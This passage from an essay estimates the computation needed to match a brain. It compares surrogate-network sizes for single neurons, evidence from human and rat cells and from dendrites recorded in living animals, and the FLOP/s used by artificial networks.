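Their model, the ELM neuron, stores its recent history instead of recalculating it. It has about 20 memory units, each of which holds a number that fades at its own rate. Every millisecond, a small network with one hidden layer takes the current synaptic inputs and the old memory values and produces a change Δ*m* for each unit. The unit then takes the value

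*m*(new) = *κ* × *m*(old) + *λ*(1 − *κ*) × Δ*m*

where *κ*, a number between 0 and 1, determines how slowly the memory fades and *λ* scales the changes. A weighted sum of the memory units gives the predicted voltage and the probability of a spike.

A second version, the Branch-ELM, first adds up neighbouring inputs along 45 branches and passes only the 45 totals to the small network. This resembles the two-layer model, except that the small network can combine any branch's total with any other's, and with the memory of earlier input.

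Spieler and colleagues also trained an LSTM, a standard type of network with memory. The table gives the size each network needed to reach an AUC of about 0.991 on the simulated cell. The FLOP/s figures follow Carlsmith's method, with two FLOP per parameter per millisecond.

| Surrogate network | Parameters | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons | FLOP/s for 16 billion cortical neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
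| Convolutional, seven layers | about 9.2 million | 1.8 × 10^10 | 1.8 × 10^21 | 2.9 × 10^20 |
| LSTM | 266,000 | 5.3 × 10^8 | 5.3 × 10^19 | 8.5 × 10^18 |
| ELM | 53,000 | 1.1 × 10^8 | 1.1 × 10^19 | 1.7 × 10^18 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | 1.6 × 10^7 | 1.6 × 10^18 | 2.6 × 10^17 |
| Branch-ELM, smallest | 5,329 | 1.1 × 10^7 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 1.7 × 10^17 |

The estimates in the last two rows can be reduced further. In the 8,104-parameter model, 4,500 of the parameters are synaptic weights, 100 for each branch, which are used only when a spike arrives. Every synaptic input fades at the same rate, so a program can keep one fading total per branch instead of thousands of separate values. Only the other 3,600 or so weights are used every millisecond. That gives roughly 7 × 10^17 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons, or 1.2 × 10^17 for the cortical neurons alone. The smallest version gives about 5 × 10^17 and 8 ×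 10^16.

The simulated cell that gave 10^21 FLOP/s in 2020 is now compatible with a figure near the top of Carlsmith's range, at the same precision and the same one-millisecond time step. Almost all of the reduction comes from choosing a better network. The new sizes are also upper bounds, since nobody has shown that 5,329 parameters is the minimum.

The Branch-ELM relies on inputs being grouped with their neighbours on the dendrites, and it performs worse when their order is scrambled. This is a fair assumption for a brain estimate, because a model would include each synapse's position as part of the anatomy. A more serious limitation is that all these networks imitate one simulated rat cell under one kind of random input. A different cell, or input that clusters on particular branches, might need a larger network.

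### How the required size depends on precision

Spieler and colleagues acknowledge that the size of their model depends on what counts as a good enough fit. They took the threshold of 0.991 from Beniaguev's team, and it doesn't come from any measurement of how precise a neuron has to be for the brain to work.

A lower standard of accuracy would require much less computation. One of their smallest models, an integrate-and-fire neuron with 1,280 parameters trained on the same data, reached an AUC of 0.9117. It ranks about 9% of pairs wrongly, compared with about 0.9% for the smallest Branch-ELM. Counted by spikes, it needs at most about 21 FLOP per millisecond, or 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. The smallest Branch-ELM needs more than 200 times as much computation.

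Whether the brain needs the extra precision depends partly on how much the timing of single spikes matters. Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are enough in many contexts but not all. Barn owls, for instance, use very precise spike timing to locate sounds. When Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman changed a single spike in a large simulated network, its firing pattern reorganised completely within half a second. Noise constantly shifts spikes in real brains, yet they keep working, so they probably don't rely on exact timing everywhere.

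A low standard can also hide what a model is missing. Dehghani (2026), in *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?*, compares choosing a neuron model to choosing a ruler for measuring a coastline, where a shorter ruler follows more bays and gives a longer measurement. One example is an imaginary neuron with three on-off inputs on each of two branches. It fires with a probability of 6% at baseline, 46% when all three inputs on one branch are active, and 86% when all six are. A model that adds up separate effects of the six inputs captures only 55% of the information they carry about firing. If an observer records just one coarse total at the soma, a simple model captures 100% of the information in that total. But the total contains 85% less information than the six inputs, so the perfect score doesn't show that the model captures how the neuron works.

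Dehghani also measured how a toy model's error changed with its number of dendritic subunits. The mean squared error fell from 0.042 with one subunit to 0.015 with 24, and by the fitted trend, halving the error takes about nine times as many subunits. These numbers apply only to the toy model, and Dehghani did not measure how the size of a surrogate for a realistic neuron grows with precision. Dehghani concludes that the right level of detail depends on which output a model has to predict and under which disturbances. A surrogate that predicts spikes well under random input could still fail when inhibition silences one particular branch.

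## Human neurons, learned tasks and living brains: evidence up to 2026

The size of a surrogate network measures how hard a neuron is to imitate, not how much useful computing the neuron does. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't do a supercomputer's work. Similarly, a transistor in a digital chip only has to be on or off, yet even a rough description of its electrical behaviour takes three equations with 22 parameters.

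Some neurons may compute functions that are much simpler than their biophysics. One locust neuron helps the animal jump away from approaching objects, and researchers think the biophysics of its dendrites and cell body implements a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition. As Carlsmith notes, a model could perform those operations directly. This would take perhaps a few dozen FLOP each time, regardless of how many channels and compartments a faithful simulation of the cell requires.

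Beniaguev's team proposed teaching a layer 5 pyramidal neuron a task that a deep network can do, such as classifying handwritten digits, as a more direct test than training a network to imitate the neuron. Carlsmith agreed that it would be very strong evidence against the simple models if a neuron could do a useful task thought to need a very large network. Paul Christiano was very sceptical that a single cortical neuron could classify digits. Digit classification is also a weak test, because it doesn't need a deep network. Ten linear units, one per digit, correctly classify about 90% of the images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits.

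### Training a simulated neuron

Nobody can set thousands of synapses on a living neuron one by one, so researchers have tried the test in simulation. Even there, they need to know which way to change each synapse. Software can easily calculate how a small change to any input of a deep network would alter its output, because the network is differentiable. This calculation is much harder for a detailed neuron model. Beniaguev's thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023), proposes doing it on the surrogate network instead.

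Ido Aizenbud and colleagues developed this into a method called TwinProp, which they present in the preprint *What can a neuron compute* (2026). They train a deep network to imitate a detailed model of a rat layer 5 pyramidal neuron. Then they give the network a task and use backpropagation, the standard way of tracing errors back through a network, to adjust each synapse's strength and its location on the dendrites. Finally, they test the adjusted synapses in the detailed model.

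The simulated neuron learned to classify natural images and sounds, and was clearly more accurate than a perceptron (a single artificial point neuron) or a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It also solved ten-input parity, the task of determining whether an odd number of inputs are on.

Parity is hard for a point neuron because switching on any input must reverse the answer, whatever the other inputs are, while in a weighted sum each input always pushes the total in the same direction. The best possible single threshold unit classifies only 62% of ten-input patterns correctly. The simulated neuron did markedly worse at its tasks when the team removed NMDA and other voltage-dependent mechanisms or collapsed the dendritic structure, so its advantage over a point neuron seems to depend on its dendrites.

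These results weaken Christiano's doubt, although they come from a simulated cell and not a living one. They do much less for a high FLOP/s figure. A small network can compute ten-input parity exactly, using one hidden layer of ten threshold units. Unit 1 turns on if at least one input is on, unit 2 if at least two are on, and so on up to ten. The output unit adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones. With seven inputs on, the first seven units are on and the sum is

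1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1

The sum is 0 when an even number of inputs are on. The whole calculation takes about 110 operations, even if each hidden unit sums the inputs separately. The seven-layer surrogate network needs about 18 million FLOP per millisecond. The neuron's ability to compute parity shows that it is more than a point neuron, but can't justify an estimate of millions of operations.

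The compute needed for the image task is less obvious. A FLOP/s estimate should be based on the smallest ordinary network that does equally well on the same inputs. If ten hidden units were enough, each receiving 1,278 inputs, and the network ran ten times a second, it would need about 260,000 FLOP/s, or 2.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. A hundred hidden units would raise the total to 2.6 × 10^17, which is above Carlsmith's range but still thousands of times below the surrogate's 2 × 10^21.

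It's also unclear whether a brain could find these synaptic settings, since a neuron can't use backpropagation through a digital copy of itself. In *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, researchers trained a detailed layer 5 model with the much simpler perceptron rule, which adjusts the synapses after each wrong answer. The cell learned to sort patterns and recognise noisy versions of them about as well as an artificial point neuron did. These tasks gave it less opportunity to outperform a point neuron than parity would have, and it had only excitatory synapses. Still, a cell that can compute more than a point neuron may not do so if its learning rule can't find the necessary synaptic settings.

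### Human and rat neurons

The cell behind the estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s came from a rat. Aizenbud's team has since compared the two species, in a paper that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in July 2026. They trained networks of one fixed size, with three layers of 128 units, to imitate 24 models of cortical pyramidal neurons, 12 from rats and 12 from humans. They converted each network's AUC into a Functional Complexity Index:

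FCI = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

A neuron scores 0 if the network reaches an AUC of 0.999 and 1 if it reaches only 0.9. In the team's data release, *FCI neuron TCNs*, the rat cells score between 0.19 and 0.25 and the human cells between 0.31 and 0.43. The average AUC is about 0.9972 for rat cells and 0.9942 for human cells. The gap remains among models from the Blue Brain Project alone, so it isn't simply due to differences in how laboratories build their models.

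An earlier preprint of the study, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, attributes the difference mainly to the larger membrane area and branching pattern of human dendrites, and to the density and nonlinearity of their NMDA receptors. Steigman (2026), in a Hebrew University announcement titled *The Secret of Human Intelligence*, goes further and equates how hard a neuron is to imitate with its computational power. The hurricane example shows why that inference is unsafe, and the index doesn't measure what a human neuron can learn to do.

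It does suggest that figures scaled up from rat cells are somewhat low for a given standard of accuracy. It is hard to say how low, because the index compares errors at a fixed network size, while a FLOP/s estimate depends on the size needed to reach a fixed error. In Dehghani's toy model, halving the error took about nine times as many subunits. If surrogates for human neurons followed the same trend, which there is no particular reason to expect, the smallest Branch-ELM's figure for the cortex would rise from about 8 × 10^16 to 7 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

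Counting subunits gives a smaller correction. In *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025) describe simulations of cells from layers 2 and 3, near the surface of the cortex. The human dendrites could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in the rat. If each of these spikes counts as one subunit, and the FLOP values are the same as for the two-layer model, the estimate for one neuron rises from 165 to 286 FLOP per millisecond. The whole-brain estimate rises from 1.7 × 10^16 to 2.9 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is still within Carlsmith's range.

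### Dendrites in real cells

All 24 models in the comparison have passive dendrites, so the index leaves out a new kind of calcium spike that Albert Gidon and colleagues reported in 2020 in dendrites in the upper layers of the human cortex. According to Shapira and colleagues, the dendrite produces the spike when either of two input pathways is active, but not when both are. This resembles exclusive-or (XOR), which is parity with two inputs. Theorists had thought that a single neuron could not compute XOR, according to Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Computational Power Found in the Arms of Neurons*.

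XOR is a problem for the point neuron as a model, but it costs almost nothing to add. If *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, then

XOR(*x*, *y*) = 1 − |*x* + *y* − 1|

which takes about four operations. The calcium spike changes the shape of a subunit's nonlinearity, from a curve that levels off to one that rises and falls. The number of subunits stays the same, and the FLOP/s estimate depends mostly on that number.

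Recordings from living animals are more informative than slices of tissue, which can't show which inputs arrive in a working brain. For *Parallel independent voltage computing along dendrites of CA3 pyramidal neurons* (*Science*, July 2026), Asako Noguchi, Satoshi Terada, Attila Losonczy and colleagues imaged the voltage of dendrites and cell bodies in the hippocampus of mice that ran through virtual environments and received water at certain places. According to UT Southwestern's *Dendrites may be key to learning and memory, study suggests* (2026), the activity of dendrites and cell bodies mostly matched in familiar environments. After the researchers moved the reward, the cell bodies adjusted quickly while some dendrites kept their old pattern. In a new environment, some dendrites changed before the cell body did.

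Losonczy told Scientific American, in *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells' computing power*, that dendrites "dramatically expand" what a neuron can compute. The recordings support the idea that a cell contains several units that can act separately, but they don't measure how much computation each unit does. A branch that retains a memory of the old reward site needs some stored numbers of its own, but if those numbers change only as the mouse learns, updating them takes few FLOP/s. It is also uncertain whether the computation happens in the dendrites. In Mesa (2026), *Dendrites compute independently of cell body*, the neuroscientist Gabrielle Girardeau points out that CA3 neurons are so densely connected to one another that some of the apparent independence could come from the surrounding network.

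Recordings from the cortex gave quite different results. In *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo*, Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues (2026) imaged several dendrites of the same layer 2/3 neuron at once in living mice. Voltages in branches more than 300 micrometres apart had a correlation of 0.73 under anaesthesia and 0.50 in awake mice. Because of noise, even identical voltages would have given correlations of only about 0.94 and 0.85, respectively. Brief events confined to one branch occurred about three times a minute in awake mice, and none triggered a spike at the soma. The team concluded that the upper dendrites of these cells act largely as one electrical compartment.

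Francioni, Padamsey and Rochefort (2019), in *High and asymmetric somato-dendritic coupling of V1 layer 5 neurons*, had found much the same using calcium imaging in the visual cortex of awake mice. Most signals in the far dendrites spread through the whole tuft and coincided with activity in the trunk and soma. Calcium signals are slow, so this method can miss brief local events that the 2026 voltage imaging is fast enough to detect. Voltage imaging in navigating mice also showed that two or three compartments captured most of the dynamics in CA1, the part of the hippocampus on which Poirazi and colleagues based their model.

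The awake correlation of 0.50 allows for some independence, and the layer 2/3 mice were sitting quietly rather than solving a task. Even so, their dendrites were far less active than older measurements would suggest. Jason Moore and colleagues, whom Carlsmith cites, reported in 2017 that dendrites spiked five times as often as cell bodies during slow-wave sleep and ten times as often during exploration. For a neuron that fires once a second, the exploration figure implies 600 dendritic spikes a minute, compared with three isolated events in the 2026 mice. The animals, methods and definitions of an event all differed, so neither rate is safe to apply to the whole brain.

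Moore's team suggested that dendritic spikes might dominate the brain's energy use, and Carlsmith reasons that if they do, they must be important for something. But their function could be fairly mundane. The neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith told Open Philanthropy that some active mechanisms may only stop distant inputs from fading on the way to the soma, which would make a real neuron behave more like a point neuron. A high spike rate also wouldn't raise the FLOP/s estimate much, because a subunit model that updates every millisecond already includes a thousand updates a second, whether the dendrite spikes once or ten times in that time.

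Recordings of whole populations also give some direct support for treating neurons as simple units. Lynn (2026), in *Simple Input–Output Dependencies Explain Neuronal Activity*, modelled neurons in the mouse hippocampus and visual cortex and in the brain of the worm *C. elegans*. A logistic function of a weighted sum, the form of a single artificial neuron, explained more than 90% of the variability in their activity. For the median neuron, five well-chosen inputs were enough. But the inputs were the activity of other neurons, not the spikes arriving at each synapse, so the fit can't show what the dendrites did with those spikes. The unexplained variability could also matter, as in Baccus's example of the tiger in the bushes.

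### Networks of simple units

If dendrites make computation much more powerful, artificial networks with dendrites should outperform ordinary ones with the same resources. Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested this on image recognition in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026). They replaced the units of ResNet-18, a widely used vision network, with neurons that had 4, 16 or 64 dendrites. Each dendrite applied a nonlinearity to a weighted sum of its inputs, and the neuron added up the results.

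Adding dendrites adds weights, so a fair comparison with point neurons needs fewer dendritic neurons. A layer of *D* point neurons that receives input from *D* others has *D*² weights. If each neuron has *K* dendrites, each connected to the whole previous layer, the layer has *K* × *D*² weights. Wu and colleagues therefore divided the number of neurons by √*K*. For example, a layer of eight point neurons has 64 weights, and so does a layer of four neurons with four dendrites each.

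With equal resources, the two kinds of network performed about equally well, as long as the dendritic one had at least a quarter as many neurons as the other. This held after Wu and colleagues removed 85% of the weights, and they reached similar conclusions with transformers and speech recognition. Earlier studies had found that dendrites increased a network's capacity, but Wu and colleagues attribute most of that advantage to the sparse connections in those models rather than to the dendritic nonlinearities.

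With 16 dendrites per neuron, each neuron did the work of four point neurons, but it also had four times as many weights. An estimate that counts synapses, as Carlsmith's does for transmission, would therefore include the extra work, while one that multiplies the number of neurons by a fixed number of FLOP/s would miss it. The comparison doesn't settle how to count dendritic computation in real neurons, because these artificial dendrites have no equivalent of an NMDA current that lasts for tens of milliseconds.

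Dendrites may be useful even if they add no computing power per operation. If they let a network use fewer neurons, it has fewer signals to send over long distances, and moving data takes a lot of energy. Wu and colleagues cite figures for computer chips in which adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take 64,000 times as much. The brain also devotes substantial resources to its wiring. Evolution could therefore have favoured elaborate dendrites because they save energy and space, so their existence is weak evidence for a high FLOP/s requirement.

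Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue more broadly that surprisingly few biological details shape the algorithms the brain learns. They point to networks of simple units that learn a task under a few constraints, such as non-negative firing rates and limited energy and space. Some of these networks predict what individual neurons in the brain respond to.

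Today's AI models are the largest test of what simple units can do. They compute mostly with weighted sums and simple nonlinearities, although transformers also multiply signals, which a point neuron doesn't do. In 2019, Eric Drexler looked at the FLOP/s that deep networks needed to recognise images, transcribe speech and translate text. Carlsmith reports that Drexler took the results to suggest that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match what the brain can do. Today's models are far more capable than those of 2019, and can also write software and prove mathematical theorems.

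A transformer needs roughly two FLOP per token for each parameter it uses. A model that used a trillion parameters per token and produced 100 tokens a second would therefore need about 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, well below the top of Carlsmith's range. This is only an illustration, but it casts doubt on the idea that skilled work in general needs 10^21 FLOP/s.

People still do some work better than these models, which someone who thinks dendrites are essential could cite as evidence that the models' units are too simple. This evidence is weak, because the gaps may equally come from how developers train the models.
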